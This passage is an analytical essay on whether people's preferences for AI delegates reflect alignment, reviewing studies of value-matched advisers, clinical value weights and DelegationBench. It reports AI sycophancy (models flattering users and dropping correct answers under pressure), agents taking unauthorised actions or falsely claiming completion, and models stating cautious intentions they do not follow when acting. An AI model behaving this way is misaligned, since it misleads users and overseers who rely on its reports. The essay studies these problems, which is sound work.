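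Clinicians' preferences seem to depend less on length and formatting. *MedArena* (2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who put their own medical questions to 12 models, and the models' ranking stayed stable after adjusting for style. But in explaining their choices, the clinicians mentioned depth, detail and clarity more often than accuracy, so the stable ranking is not evidence that accuracy decided their votes.

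Style control can remove only the effects of features that someone has measured. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes adding emojis and emotional tone to those features. Flattery and unjustified certainty could still win votes without adding length or formatting. The right adjustment also varies by task. In August 2025, the leaderboard's operators noticed that style had different effects on answers based on web searches and returned to the unadjusted ranking for them, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

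The calculation also has no term for a model's aims. A model that writes plain, accurate answers in the arena would keep its high score even if it misused its access when acting for someone. In October 2026, Arena launched a separate Alignment Index, which uses records of AI agents at work to track failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims to have finished a task.

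## Whether resemblance to the delegator is a sign of alignment

A leaderboard pools the votes of thousands of people, but a delegator wants an AI that serves her own aims. Since she can't see an AI's aims, she may look for one that seems to think like her.

### Four kinds of resemblance

Suppose Maria rents a flat to an elderly man for much less than she could charge. She cares more about loyalty to him than about the extra income. She is about to spend a year abroad and wants an AI agent to manage the flat, so she asks several agents what they would do about the rent. An agent could resemble her in any of these ways:

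- **Style.** It writes as she does, in short, dry sentences.
- **Conclusion.** It recommends leaving the rent alone, as she would, but only because finding a new tenant would cost more than a higher rent would bring in.
- **Reasons.** It argues from loyalty to the tenant but recommends a small increase, because otherwise Maria may have to sell the flat and he would lose his home.
- **Values.** It puts loyalty before income in decisions she hasn't discussed with it, such as what to do if he misses two payments.

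Maria needs an agent that resembles her in values, so that when she isn't there, it chooses what she would want on reflection. It doesn't have to feel loyal to her. Other kinds of resemblance are at best clues that it will choose this way.

A similar style is very weak evidence of alignment, because a chatbot can copy anyone's style on request. A shared conclusion is better evidence, but it can rest on the wrong reasons. The agent that worried about the cost of finding a new tenant might give the old one notice as soon as a waiting list formed. Even shared reasons may not show alignment, because a language model can argue from almost any value. In Park and colleagues' experiment with three AI advisers, GPT-5.5 wrote all the advisers' replies. For each dilemma, it argued for each option from each of the two competing values.

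Repeated agreement is much better evidence than a single shared conclusion. Suppose half the agents Maria might hire put loyalty first and agree with her in 90% of cases where loyalty and income conflict, while the other half agree with her in 50% of those cases. If an agent agrees with her once, the chance that it puts loyalty first rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) = 64%. If it agrees with her five times in a row, the chance rises to 95%. The cases have to involve a real conflict, though, since almost any agent would agree that a leaking roof needs repair.

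### When a similar adviser helps

In matters of taste, people have good reason to listen to someone like themselves. *Receiving advice on matters of taste* (2011) describes four studies in which people chose music based on recommendations. Participants were strongly drawn to advisers whose past choices resembled their own, and similarity in background also mattered. People who made finer distinctions in their own tastes were more likely to want a similar adviser's opinion than the majority's.

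Suppose a listener would enjoy a harsh new album 15 points more than the average person would, on a scale of 100. If she relies on the average of many reviews, her squared error is about 15² = 225. A friend's tastes might differ from hers by only 5 points, but one person's reaction is less predictable than an average, so suppose it has an error variance of 100. Relying on the friend then gives a lower expected squared error, 5² + 100 = 125. But a listener whose tastes are only 5 points from the average should rely on the reviews, which give her a squared error of about 25.

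Müller-Trede, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, in *The wisdom of crowds in matters of taste*, present a model in which the benefit of consulting a crowd depends partly on how similar its preferences are to one's own. A summary from IESE, the business school where Müller-Trede works, explains that how much a film will earn is a matter of fact, while how much a particular person will enjoy it is a matter of taste.

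On questions of fact, similarity can be a drawback. Suppose Maria and a friend each estimate the market rent for her flat, and each is typically wrong by £100. If their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates is typically wrong by about £71. But if they have read the same few adverts, their errors may have a correlation of 0.8, and the average is typically wrong by £95. Maria would do better to consult a stranger who is typically wrong by £120 for unrelated reasons, because averaging her estimate with the stranger's would give a typical error of £78.

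If Maria hands over the estimate completely, only the other person's accuracy matters. But she may misjudge it, because a friend who makes the same mistakes will seem to confirm what she already believes. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, in *Exploiting the wisdom of others*, argue that people's own opinions are a main obstacle to using other people's opinions well, and that people could make better factual estimates by suspending their own judgment.

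People also seem to follow advisers who resemble them when the resemblance has little to do with the question. *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration* (Bao, Danwitz and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2009 study by Gino and colleagues as evidence that people are more willing to follow advice from those they see as similar, for instance because they come from the same region. A shared home town may help predict which music two people like, but it is little help in working out what a boiler should cost.

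Most delegated decisions involve both preferences and beliefs. Maria wants an agent that shares her view of how much income to give up for her tenant's sake, but she has no reason to want one that shares her beliefs about rents and boilers. An impression that an agent "thinks like me" doesn't distinguish shared preferences from shared beliefs. Resemblance is more useful when it concerns only the delegator's preferences. Bao and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Capponi and colleagues in which clients were especially willing to follow an automated investment adviser that adapted to their attitude to risk, and this also led to better investment strategies.

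### Advisers matched to people's values

Park and colleagues tried to separate resemblance in conclusions from resemblance in reasons. In one of their eight dilemmas, a pianist's friend keeps asking her to play at charity events without pay. For a participant whose questionnaire answers put loyalty to friends above personal success, the advisers replied roughly as follows:

| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason |
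|---|---|---|
| Full match | Play for free | Your friend is relying on you |
| Matched decision only | Play for free | Influential people will hear you |
| Matched reasons only | Charge a fee | Hidden resentment would damage the friendship |

The 121 participants first chose which adviser they would ask about each dilemma. Then, for new tasks, they chose an adviser or "none" without seeing what any adviser would do. The adviser columns below exclude the "none" choices.

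| | Full match | Decision only | Reasons only | Chose none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ask about a dilemma** | 31% | 29% | 40% | not offered |
| **Consult on personal messages** | 41% | 30% | 29% | 11% |
| **Consult on decisions affecting others** | 34% | 30% | 36% | 13% |
| **Draft advice to a friend** | 38% | 32% | 29% | 27% |
| **Act on personal messages** | 34% | 33% | 33% | 37% |
| **Act on decisions affecting others** | 32% | 34% | 34% | 40% |

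Twenty-eight participants wouldn't let any adviser act for them in any of the six tasks. People with stronger value priorities were more likely to refuse help with drafting. The refusal rate was 16% in the third of participants with the weakest priorities and 41% in the third with the strongest. Such caution would be sensible, since people with strong priorities have more to lose from a delegate that doesn't share them. But the relationship was weaker for refusing to let an adviser act, and there it could be due to chance.

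Park and colleagues suggest that the 40% who chose the reasons-only adviser may have appreciated a different point of view grounded in their own values. If so, people would often prefer an adviser that disagrees with them, as long as they respect its reasons.

### Two advisers for one option

The 40% has a simpler explanation. For every dilemma, two advisers recommended the option that a participant's questionnaire scores favoured, and the reasons-only adviser recommended the other. Suppose people ignored the reasons and chose any adviser that recommended what they wanted to do. If they wanted the option their scores favoured in 60% of cases, the two advisers recommending it would get about 30% each, and the reasons-only adviser would get the remaining 40%. The actual split was 40%, 31% and 29%.

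On this reading, most choices went to an adviser recommending the option that the participant's scores favoured, and the reasons-only adviser came first because it alone recommended the other option and so received the remaining 40%. If people had been equally likely to want either option, it would have received 50%. Park and colleagues do not raise this possibility in their discussion or limitations, though they note that the result seems to reflect interest in the alternative recommendation as well as the matching reasons.

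The comparison between the full match and the decision-only adviser avoids the problem, because both recommended the same option. The full match led by only 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3.7 to 7.2, so matching reasons made no detectable difference. This may be partly because people had trouble telling the reasons apart. When Park and colleagues tested the replies beforehand, other readers could usually identify the value behind a single reply. But when those readers compared two replies that recommended the same option, they rated the difference between the reasons at only 3.02 out of 5.

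It is also quite plausible that participants often wanted the option that went against their scores. The questionnaire measures general values, and 88% of participants put concern for others above personal success. In dilemmas where the two conflicted, the reasons-only adviser therefore usually recommended the more self-interested option, such as charging the friend or taking a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics. Someone who cares deeply about friendship may still want to charge a friend who pays her other performers. Participants preferred the reasons-only adviser more strongly in these dilemmas than in the others. Park and colleagues do not report asking participants what they would have done, which would have helped test this explanation.

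A fourth adviser would also have helped. GPT-5.5 had already written the missing replies, which recommended the option that a participant's scores didn't favour and argued for it from the value the participant ranked lower. With two advisers for each option, people who chose purely by recommendation would have split 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. If reasons mattered too, the adviser with matching reasons would have been chosen more often than the other adviser in its pair.

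The same explanation may account for some of the change when participants turned to new tasks. They couldn't see the advisers' recommendations, so they couldn't choose the adviser they agreed with. If their choices had then spread evenly, the reasons-only adviser would have lost its 8.3-point lead over the full match. The actual shift towards the full match was 12.9 points, with an interval from 5.0 to 20.6. Because that interval includes 8.3, the data are compatible with people caring more about a matching decision when they delegate, but also with the lead disappearing because participants had no recommendations to compare.

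Among participants willing to let an adviser act, no adviser was clearly preferred. This is only weak evidence that people don't care whether a delegate shares their values. The interval for the full match's lead over the reasons-only adviser runs from −9.6 to 12.9 points, so the study could have missed a substantial preference. The tasks were also hypothetical, and all three advisers matched the participant in at least one respect, so the study couldn't test whether people prefer a matching adviser to one that matches them in neither.

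Participants' explanations for their favourite adviser are a bigger problem for the shared-aims view. Of the 95 people who gave one, 31 said the adviser matched their own thinking, values or choices. Of those 31, nine had picked the full match, 12 the decision-only adviser and 10 the reasons-only adviser. So a participant's claim that an adviser thought as they did was weak evidence that it matched their questionnaire scores. The numbers are small, and the scores may be a poor measure of what these people wanted.

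### Matching how people explore

Bao and colleagues tested whether people follow an algorithm more readily if it shares their habits. Participants chose repeatedly among ten boxes whose average payouts differed and were unknown at the start. They could explore by trying boxes they knew little about, or exploit by returning to the best box so far. They were paid more if they collected more points.

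Everyone first played without help, so the researchers could estimate how much each person tended to explore. A control group then continued alone, while the other participants received advice from an algorithm that leaned towards exploring, one that leaned towards exploiting or one in between. The algorithm based its advice on the results of the participant's own choices, and participants could ignore the advice. The analysis covered 587 people.

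All three versions of the algorithm improved people's choices. People were no more willing to follow an algorithm that explored about as much as they did, but they were more likely to follow one that explored less. This may be because its advice changed less from one round to the next and they took this consistency as a sign of expertise. In the published version of the study, Danwitz, Dvorak and colleagues (2025) add that people were reluctant to follow the more exploratory algorithm even though its advice helped them.

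This counts against the idea that people always favour a delegate that resembles them, but it is a poor test of whether they recognise shared values. The participants and algorithms all had the same goal, to score as many points as possible, and differed only in strategy. Maria would face a similar choice if all her agents put loyalty first but searched for plumbers in different ways. The preference for consistent advice fits the appearance view better, because consistent advice can look expert even when it is no better.

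An AI can still be more useful to a person if it shares her habits. *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2018) reports an earlier experiment with the same kind of task. Among people who mostly stuck with the best option so far, 39% did best with an AI partner that did the same. Only 16% did best with a more sophisticated partner, even though it scored higher playing alone. So a similar partner may help someone even if she wouldn't seek it out.

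### AI that takes the user's side

An AI can also resemble its user because it adapts to whatever she seems to think. Researchers call this tendency to agree with or flatter users sycophancy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports that Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models changed correct answers under pressure and gave more favourable feedback on work users claimed as their own. They also found that people's recorded preferences could favour answers that agreed with the user even when those answers were no more truthful.

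Early studies mostly looked at agreement about facts. Myra Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied models' approval of what users have done. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

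The researchers then tested how approval affects people. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined they had written such a post and read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In another, 800 participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were when the AI took their side. Participants rated trust from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

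| | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief that they were in the right** | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| **Willingness to make amends** | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| **Trust in the AI's ability** | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| **Trust in the AI's morals** | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| **Likelihood of using it again** | +0.83 | +0.61 |

Trust in the AI's morals is especially relevant to alignment because it combined ratings of qualities such as integrity, truthfulness and goodwill, which comes close to measuring whether people think an AI has good values. People rated the AI that approved of them modestly higher, by about half a point, although both versions in the live conversations were the same model with different instructions.

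A further experiment with 801 people compared the effect of approval with the effect of labeling the reply as written by a human or an AI. Approval raised moral trust by about 0.7 points, and the human label raised it by about 1.1. People trusted the supposed AI less, but its approval was just as likely to convince them that they were in the right. Someone who says she wouldn't trust an AI's moral judgment may therefore still let it influence her own.

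However, the "non-sycophantic" AI in the live conversations was not an honest adviser, because it disapproved of participants whether or not they deserved it. Many of the conflicts were ambiguous, and a participant who had behaved reasonably was right to trust it less. The experiments with imagined conflicts partly avoid this problem, because the Reddit community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. But none of the experiments included a neutral AI. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, which makes a neutral condition hard to design. So the results show that people trust an AI that takes their side more than one that condemns them, but not how a balanced adviser would compare.

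People may not recognise one-sided approval. A 2025 preprint of the paper reports that participants described the approving AI as "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the disapproving one. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews research in which people rated agreeable models as less biased. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author of the experiments on conflicts, told Stanford University (2026) that users know models flatter them. That general knowledge may not help them much in a particular conversation, where flattery can look like good judgment.

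These results seem to conflict with Park and colleagues' main finding, that people most often chose an adviser that recommended against the option their values favoured. But that experiment defined agreement by a questionnaire score, not by anything the participant had said. The findings would be compatible if participants mostly chose whichever adviser recommended what they already wanted to do.

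### Disagreement with a default chatbot

Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy before agreement (the "objective" version), and two told to please the user, one more strongly than the other. All four scored 53% to 54% on a general knowledge test. On another test, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The objective version ended up right on 82% of those questions, the version with no special instructions on 60%, and the one told more strongly to please the user on 9%.

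The researchers then randomly assigned each of 200 people to one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On average, people rated their trust in the objective version at 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary one. They also found it less respectful and less satisfying. The two versions told to please users did no better than the ordinary chatbot on any of these measures.

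Making a chatbot more agreeable doesn't always make people trust it more. The ordinary version was already quite agreeable, which may have left little room for trust to increase. For example, when users said they really liked a piece of work, its feedback became more positive in 95% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

The lower trust in the objective version doesn't prove that people trust an AI less for being accurate. Participants discussed matters of opinion with it and never saw its results on the factual tests. It was also instructed to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers brief, so people may have objected to its manner more than to its disagreement. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the two. Doing so would require a version that disagreed just as often but more warmly.

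Disagreement also made some people less confident in their opinion, which a good adviser might want. This happened in 14% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 4% with the ordinary one, although the result is less certain than the difference in trust. If some of these people had been overconfident, the objective version was the more useful adviser, even though people trusted it less.

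### Telling shared values from flattery

Flattery makes even repeated agreement poor evidence of alignment. Suppose a third of the agents Maria might hire put loyalty first and agree with her in 90% of difficult cases. Another third don't put loyalty first and agree with her in 50%. The rest are flatterers, who agree with whatever she seems to want. Maria has told all the agents how fond she is of her tenant, so the flatterers know what she wants. If an agent then agrees with her five times in a row, the chance that it puts loyalty first is only 36%, barely up from 33%, while the chance that it is a flatterer has risen to 62%.

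She could do much better by keeping her opinion to herself. If the flatterers then had to guess and agreed with her only half the time, five matches would raise the chance that an agent puts loyalty first to 90%. A personal assistant that remembers her earlier conversations would be harder to test this way, because it might be able to infer her opinion from them.

Maria could also describe the same dispute from the tenant's side. Naveed and Fain tested their chatbots on 1,591 pairs of posts describing the same conflict from opposite sides. The ordinary version told both sides they were not in the wrong in 25% of pairs, the most agreeable version in 63%, and the objective version in 19%. Sometimes neither person is in the wrong, so these answers aren't always flattery. But if an agent says that Maria may evict her tenant when the story is told from her side, and that she may not when it is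 told from his, neither answer is evidence that the agent shares her values.

Once the delegator is abroad, an agent that agrees with whoever it is talking to will mostly be talking to other people. A builder who insists that the boiler needs replacing might get the agent to agree as easily as she did.

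## Checking delegation preferences against measured values

Maria could learn more about an agent by checking its decisions than by asking herself how much she trusts it, and the same is true for researchers. If they measured alignment by asking which delegate people prefer, preferences would track alignment by definition, and a flatterer might count as the best-aligned agent. So they need a standard for alignment that doesn't depend on those preferences.

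Researchers could look at what a delegate chooses when values conflict, whether it responds to a person's stated wishes, whether its decisions change when one important detail of a case changes, or how things turn out after someone delegates. Each measure can mislead in a different way, so a good study would use more than one.

### Choices when values conflict

Chandak and colleagues put 50 dilemmas to language models and physicians. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain. The parents want life support to continue, several clinicians think it is disproportionate, and the law allows either course. A language model drafted the dilemmas, and two physicians had to approve each one. They rejected 60 of 110 drafts, some because medical evidence would have settled the question.

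The researchers marked whether each option promotes a value (+1), violates it (−1) or leaves it alone (0). They did this for the patient's autonomy, the patient's good, the avoidance of harm, and justice. Subtracting the second option's marks from the first's gives a difference for each value. They then found the weights that best explain a model's or physician's 50 choices:

log-odds of choosing the first option = sum of (weight × difference) across the four values

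Suppose the first option promotes autonomy and violates the patient's good, while the second does the reverse. The differences are +2 for autonomy and −2 for the patient's good. Someone who keeps choosing the first option in such cases gets a high weight for autonomy. A last step converts the weights into shares that add up to 100%, apart from rounding:

| | Autonomy | Patient's good | Avoiding harm | Justice |
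|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All 25 physicians together** | 44% | 29% | 15% | 13% |
| **Physician 17** | 81% | 8% | 5% | 6% |
| **Physician 16** | 17% | 55% | 13% | 16% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 31% | 36% | 22% | 11% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 21% | 22% | 53% | 5% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 6% | 68% | 12% | 14% |

These shares make moderate differences look large. In the example above, the physicians' shares of 44% and 29% imply that they would choose the autonomy option only about 56% of the time, while GPT-5.2's shares imply that it would choose that option about 22% of the time.

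Chandak and colleagues tested 12 models in January 2026. Eight were no further from the physicians' combined priorities than 95% of individual physicians were. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) gave autonomy a share of only 6% to 13%.

This was a fairly easy test to pass because the physicians differed so much. Some of that spread was probably noise, since each physician answered each case only once. A second statistical method, which allowed more for this noise, gave four more models at least an 88% probability of falling outside the physicians' range.

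The marks are another weak point, because when eight physicians marked the options again, pairs of them agreed on an average of only 59% of the marks. With the new marks, the top value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, but the order of the models by closeness to the physicians changed little. So the method shows which models resemble the panel more reliably than it shows which value a model puts first.

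A model's choices also depend on the role it is given, and Chandak and colleagues told theirs to answer as an experienced physician. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes a short boy with low growth hormone levels. GPT-4 recommended treatment when answering as a specialist in children's hormones, and gave reasons for refusing to pay when answering as an insurer's representative. Researchers therefore have to test a delegate in the role it will have.

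### The same answer every time

Chandak and colleagues gave each model every case ten times. In 82% of the cases, a typical model made the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten. Models were about as consistent on cases that split the physicians as on cases that didn't.

Consistency helps a delegator, because she can learn a lot about a consistent delegate from a few decisions. But it also changes who gets the care they want. Suppose 60% of patients in some situation would want life support to continue and 40% would want it to stop, and physicians are split the same way. A randomly chosen physician would agree with the patient 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A model that always recommends continuing would agree with 60% of patients. It does better on average, but it always fails the same 40%, who can't get a different answer by asking it again but might get one from a second physician.

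The models' explanations gave little sign of this. On average, they mentioned 86% of the values at stake on the two sides. Anyone who judges a delegate by how thoughtfully it writes could therefore be misled. For example, a patient who read such a balanced discussion might think the model had nearly recommended the other option, when it would have recommended the same one almost every time.

On 25 July 2026, the researchers repeated the test with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It was even more consistent, giving the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 46 of the 50 cases, compared with 40 for GPT-5.2. Its share for autonomy doubled to 12%, its share for justice fell from 14% to 6%, and the model was now just inside the physicians' range. Its usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's in six cases. Someone who had learned to trust GPT-5.2 with such decisions could not have known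 which ones would change, so anyone reporting a measurement or a preference needs to state which version it applies to.

### Responding to a patient's wishes

A delegate that can learn the delegator's priorities doesn't need them built in. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested whether four models changed their recommendations when patients said what mattered to them. The two cases were a patient on chemotherapy and a patient with chest discomfort. Basu either added one of 12 statements to each case, for example that the patient cared more about quality of life than length of life, or left the patient's wishes out. The models rated their own recommendations from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

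The models reported taking the patient's wishes into account every time, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, or 13% to 27% of the four points possible. When a statement should have made treatment clearly more or less aggressive, the rating moved in the right direction 63% of the time for Gemini 3 Pro, 75% for GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and 100% for DeepSeek-R1.

A small change is sometimes enough. With no wishes stated, GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's averaged 2. A patient who wants gentle treatment therefore needs a bigger change from GPT-5.2 than from Claude, which could only go down by one point. The measure of size also ignores direction, so a model that moved its recommendation away from what the patient wanted would still count as responsive. Nobody checked whether the treatments changed as much as the ratings did. With two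 cases and one attempt at each, the study is better evidence that a model can acknowledge a wish without acting on it than of how often this happens.

Basu also tried to make GPT-5.2 more responsive in the chest case. Telling it to list the patient's values first didn't help, but telling it to score each treatment against those values raised the share of changes in the right direction from 50% to 62.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

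Chandak and colleagues have related evidence from three models. When they reversed a detail relevant to values, such as which treatment a patient preferred, 23% of the answers differed from the model's usual recommendation. The figure was below 9% when they only reworded the detail, and 3% when they changed nothing. So the models responded much more to content than to wording. They still usually kept the same recommendation after a reversal, which may often have been right, since the other facts of the case were unchanged.

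The main weakness of this standard is that a delegate could score very well by flattering people. A frightened patient who says "do everything" may want something else after a day's thought, but a delegate that immediately recommended the most aggressive treatment would get a perfect score. Researchers would need to ask patients again after they had had time to consider the alternatives.

### Whose values count

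Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proposed a measure of how well a model can be brought into line with a chosen set of priorities. Kohane, a physician who also worked on the study by Chandak and colleagues, took 200 pairs of invented patients and decided which patient in each pair should get an appointment first. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Advanced made the same decisions three times. They then repeated them after reading 100 of his decisions about other pairs. The Alignment Compliance Index combines two changes:

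index = (change in agreement with the physician) + λ × (change in the model's agreement with itself)

Kohane set λ to 1, so both changes counted equally. He measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o's agreement with him rose from 0.17 to 0.26, and its agreement with itself rose from −0.14 to 0.19, so its index was 0.09 + 0.33 = 0.42. The other two models agreed with him less after reading his decisions, and their indexes were negative.

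The index measures how much a model changed, not how well aligned it is. When Kohane told the models to decide by how many years of healthy life each patient would gain, GPT-4o got an index of 1.07, the highest in the study, even though its agreement with him fell to 0.09. Nearly all of that index came from GPT-4o giving identical answers each time. In an easier task, Claude agreed with him perfectly before and after reading examples, and got an index of 0.

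The index also depends on which physician or rule the model is supposed to follow. In the easier task, GPT-4o had the best index of the three models, at 0.31. When Kohane changed the standard so that patients with eye pain always came first, GPT-4o's index fell to −0.48, the worst of the three. The task had only 20 pairs and the models are from 2024, so the rankings mean little now.

A panel of physicians doesn't solve this problem. In the study by Chandak and colleagues, GPT-5.2 fell outside the panel's range, but its priorities were much closer to Physician 16's than the panel's were. On the study's measure, the distance from her priorities was about 0.02 for GPT-5.2 and 0.08 for the panel. Her priorities were only roughly estimated, from 50 choices. But if the estimate is right and she prefers GPT-5.2 to a model nearer the panel, using the panel as the standard would wrongly classify her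 choice as a misjudgment of alignment.

Anyone who claims that a delegate is aligned has to say with whom. In a test of delegation preferences, it is the delegator. This is more complicated when a physician delegates a patient's care, because what she wants on reflection presumably includes what the patient wants, and the hospital or insurer may want something else.

*The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) calls for an international effort to collect the data that such comparisons need. A major part would record the decisions that laypeople and professionals make across many clinical situations, and the decisions they think people should make. According to Mount Sinai's *A Thoughtful Way to Adopt AI in Health Care*, the project measures both how models behave by default and how far they can be aligned. Harvard Magazine reports that the project aims to test models in settings as different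 as rural India and cities in China and the United States.

Kohane also led a proposal to label medical AI tools with the values built into them, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* A label might show that a model usually agrees with the majority of insurers but not with the majority of patients. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* adds that a patient may disagree with every group's majority. The labels could help a hospital choose between models, but a study of delegation would still have to measure each delegator's priorities.

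### Agreeing without noticing what changed

Even when the right person is the standard, a delegate can agree with her often but for bad reasons. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) shows this with 156 scenarios in which an AI agent has to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Three computer science students labelled the right response to each. The scenarios include 48 pairs meant to differ in only one feature. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files. The agent could move an image to the Trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, or delete it permanently.

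Pochampally wrote a rule based only on keywords. The rule is to ask for information if the text contains one of 15 phrases, ask for permission if one of 14 risky words appears outside the user's instruction, and otherwise act. It agreed with the students' majority label in 69% of scenarios, more than eight of the ten language models did. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models responded in the intended direction in 22 to 34 of them.

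The comparison is unfair because Pochampally wrote the rule to make this point, after seeing the scenarios. But Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a similar problem. It agreed with the students more than any other model did, at 73%, yet it acted equally often in both halves of all 12 pairs that changed how serious a mistake would be.

Maria could ask an agent what it would do if her tenant missed two payments because he was in hospital, and then if he missed them because he was on a cruise. If she would treat these cases differently, an agent that recommends patience in both agrees with her in one case without sharing her reasons.

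Matched pairs can also mislead, because a delegate may respond to the right feature in the wrong way or too strongly. In 12 pairs, the second version removed the user's request for the action. In eight of these, most of the students would still have let the agent act, but the models nearly stopped acting, so they got credit for responding even though they moved away from the students' answers. It is also hard to write pairs that differ in only one way. On review, 13 of the 24 pairs about how serious a mistake would be or whether it could be undone also differed in some other way.

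When Pochampally showed Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite a proposed action, the model chose to ask for permission 47.5% of the time. When it had to do the same tasks with tools, it asked the user in 4.2% of them. All ten models asked less often when they acted, though the two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. The benchmark doesn't measure whether people want to delegate to these agents, but its results suggest that a study of that question should score agents by observing their actions, because their answers about what they would do may not be reliable.

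### How things turn out

Outcomes are hard to use as a standard, even though people delegate to get good results, because those results depend on luck and accuracy as well as alignment. Suppose one delegate's decisions turn out well for 70% of patients and another's for 60%. After ten patients each, the worse delegate will have done at least as well as the better one about 40% of the time. Researchers would need to follow many decisions to tell the two apart, and would still have to find out whether the difference came from accuracy or alignment.

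For decisions about values, researchers could ask the delegator afterwards whether she would have made the same choice. But her answer may depend on how things turned out, or on whether a human or an AI made the choice. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, notes that users have to judge whether the agent should have acted at all, as well as whether it did the job correctly. A delegator can judge this better if she writes down what she would want before she learns what the agent did.

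### A study that could separate the three views

A direct test needs decisions that depend on values, involve facts a delegate can get wrong, and have real consequences. Researchers can't let volunteers hand over real patients to experimental delegates, but they could use gifts to charity. Suppose each participant decides where to give £50 in a series of choices, and the researchers carry out one of them at random. One charity might give many children a cheap treatment, while another gives a few children an expensive operation. The study could run as follows:

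1. **Measure values.** The participant makes 40 choices with all the facts in front of her. She then reads the best arguments against each choice and can change her mind. A week later she repeats some of them, to show how consistent she is.
2. **Build delegates.** Sixteen delegates cover every combination of good or poor fit with her values, high or low accuracy, polished or plain writing, and a human or AI label. The less accurate ones work from outdated figures. To make both labels true, a human adviser and an AI apply the same priorities to the same figures, and the researchers use only the decisions on which they agree.
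3. **Ask about willingness.** She reads some of a delegate's decisions and says, from 0 to 100, how willing she would be to let it make her next ten gifts.
4. **Observe delegation.** She either hands over the ten gifts or spends the time to make them herself. A random half of participants can veto one of the delegate's decisions.
5. **Score unseen decisions.** The delegate makes 20 new choices, including matched pairs, and the participant makes the same ones with all the facts. She doesn't know that the researchers will compare them, a precaution that Ellis and Huang also took. The delegate makes each choice twice, once with its usual figures and once with correct ones. The second set measures its alignment without its factual mistakes.

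A perfect score is unrealistic because people make slips. If a participant's answers differ at random from what she really wants 8% of the time, she will give the same answer to a repeated choice about 85% of the time. A delegate that always chose what she really wanted would match 92% of her answers.

Since the researchers vary the four features independently, they can estimate the effect of good value fit by comparing the eight delegates that have it with the eight that don't. The same goes for accuracy, style and the label. In their pure forms, the three views predict:

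| | Shared aims | Appearance | Machines and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Better value fit** | More willing | Little change | Little change |
| **Higher accuracy** | More willing | Little change | Little change |
| **Polished writing** | Little change | More willing | Little change |
| **AI label instead of human** | Little change | Little change | Willingness changes, in a direction that depends on the task |
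| **Right to veto** | Matters mainly when fit or accuracy is poor | Little change | Many more people delegate |
| **Delegation compared with stated willingness** | Close match | Close match | Weak match |
| **Unseen decisions of preferred delegates** | Better than those of other delegates | No better | No better |

The real result would probably be mixed. Suppose good value fit raises willingness by 6 points, high accuracy by 10, polish by 12 and a human label by 8. People would prefer the better-aligned of two otherwise identical delegates. But they would also prefer a polished delegate with the wrong priorities to a plain one with the right ones, by 6 points. Their preferences would meet the first condition for tracking alignment but not the second.

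The number of decisions the participant reads first should also vary, perhaps between two and 20. If value fit affected her willingness to delegate only after 20 decisions, she would care about alignment but need more evidence than a survey usually provides. If it still had no effect after 20, that would be strong evidence against the shared-aims view.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in how often people delegate, such a study would need about 3,100 decisions about whether to delegate. If each participant made ten decisions, that would take 310 people, and more in practice because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

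Several studies already combine some of these measures. Ellis and Huang come closest, since they had participants delegate for money and scored the agents on new choices. But their two agents had different information about the participant, and the study didn't vary writing style or the label. Park and colleagues built advisers around each participant's values but asked only about hypothetical delegation.

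*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) describes an experiment in which 24 University of Michigan students searched a series of sites with advice from an AI. Before each mission, they rated how much they cared about protecting health compared with saving time. After each site, they rated their trust in the AI, and the researchers recorded whether they had agreed with its recommendation. The experiment measured values, trust and reliance in the same people, but the students were taking advice rather than delegating, and 24 participants are too few to separate the effects of four features.

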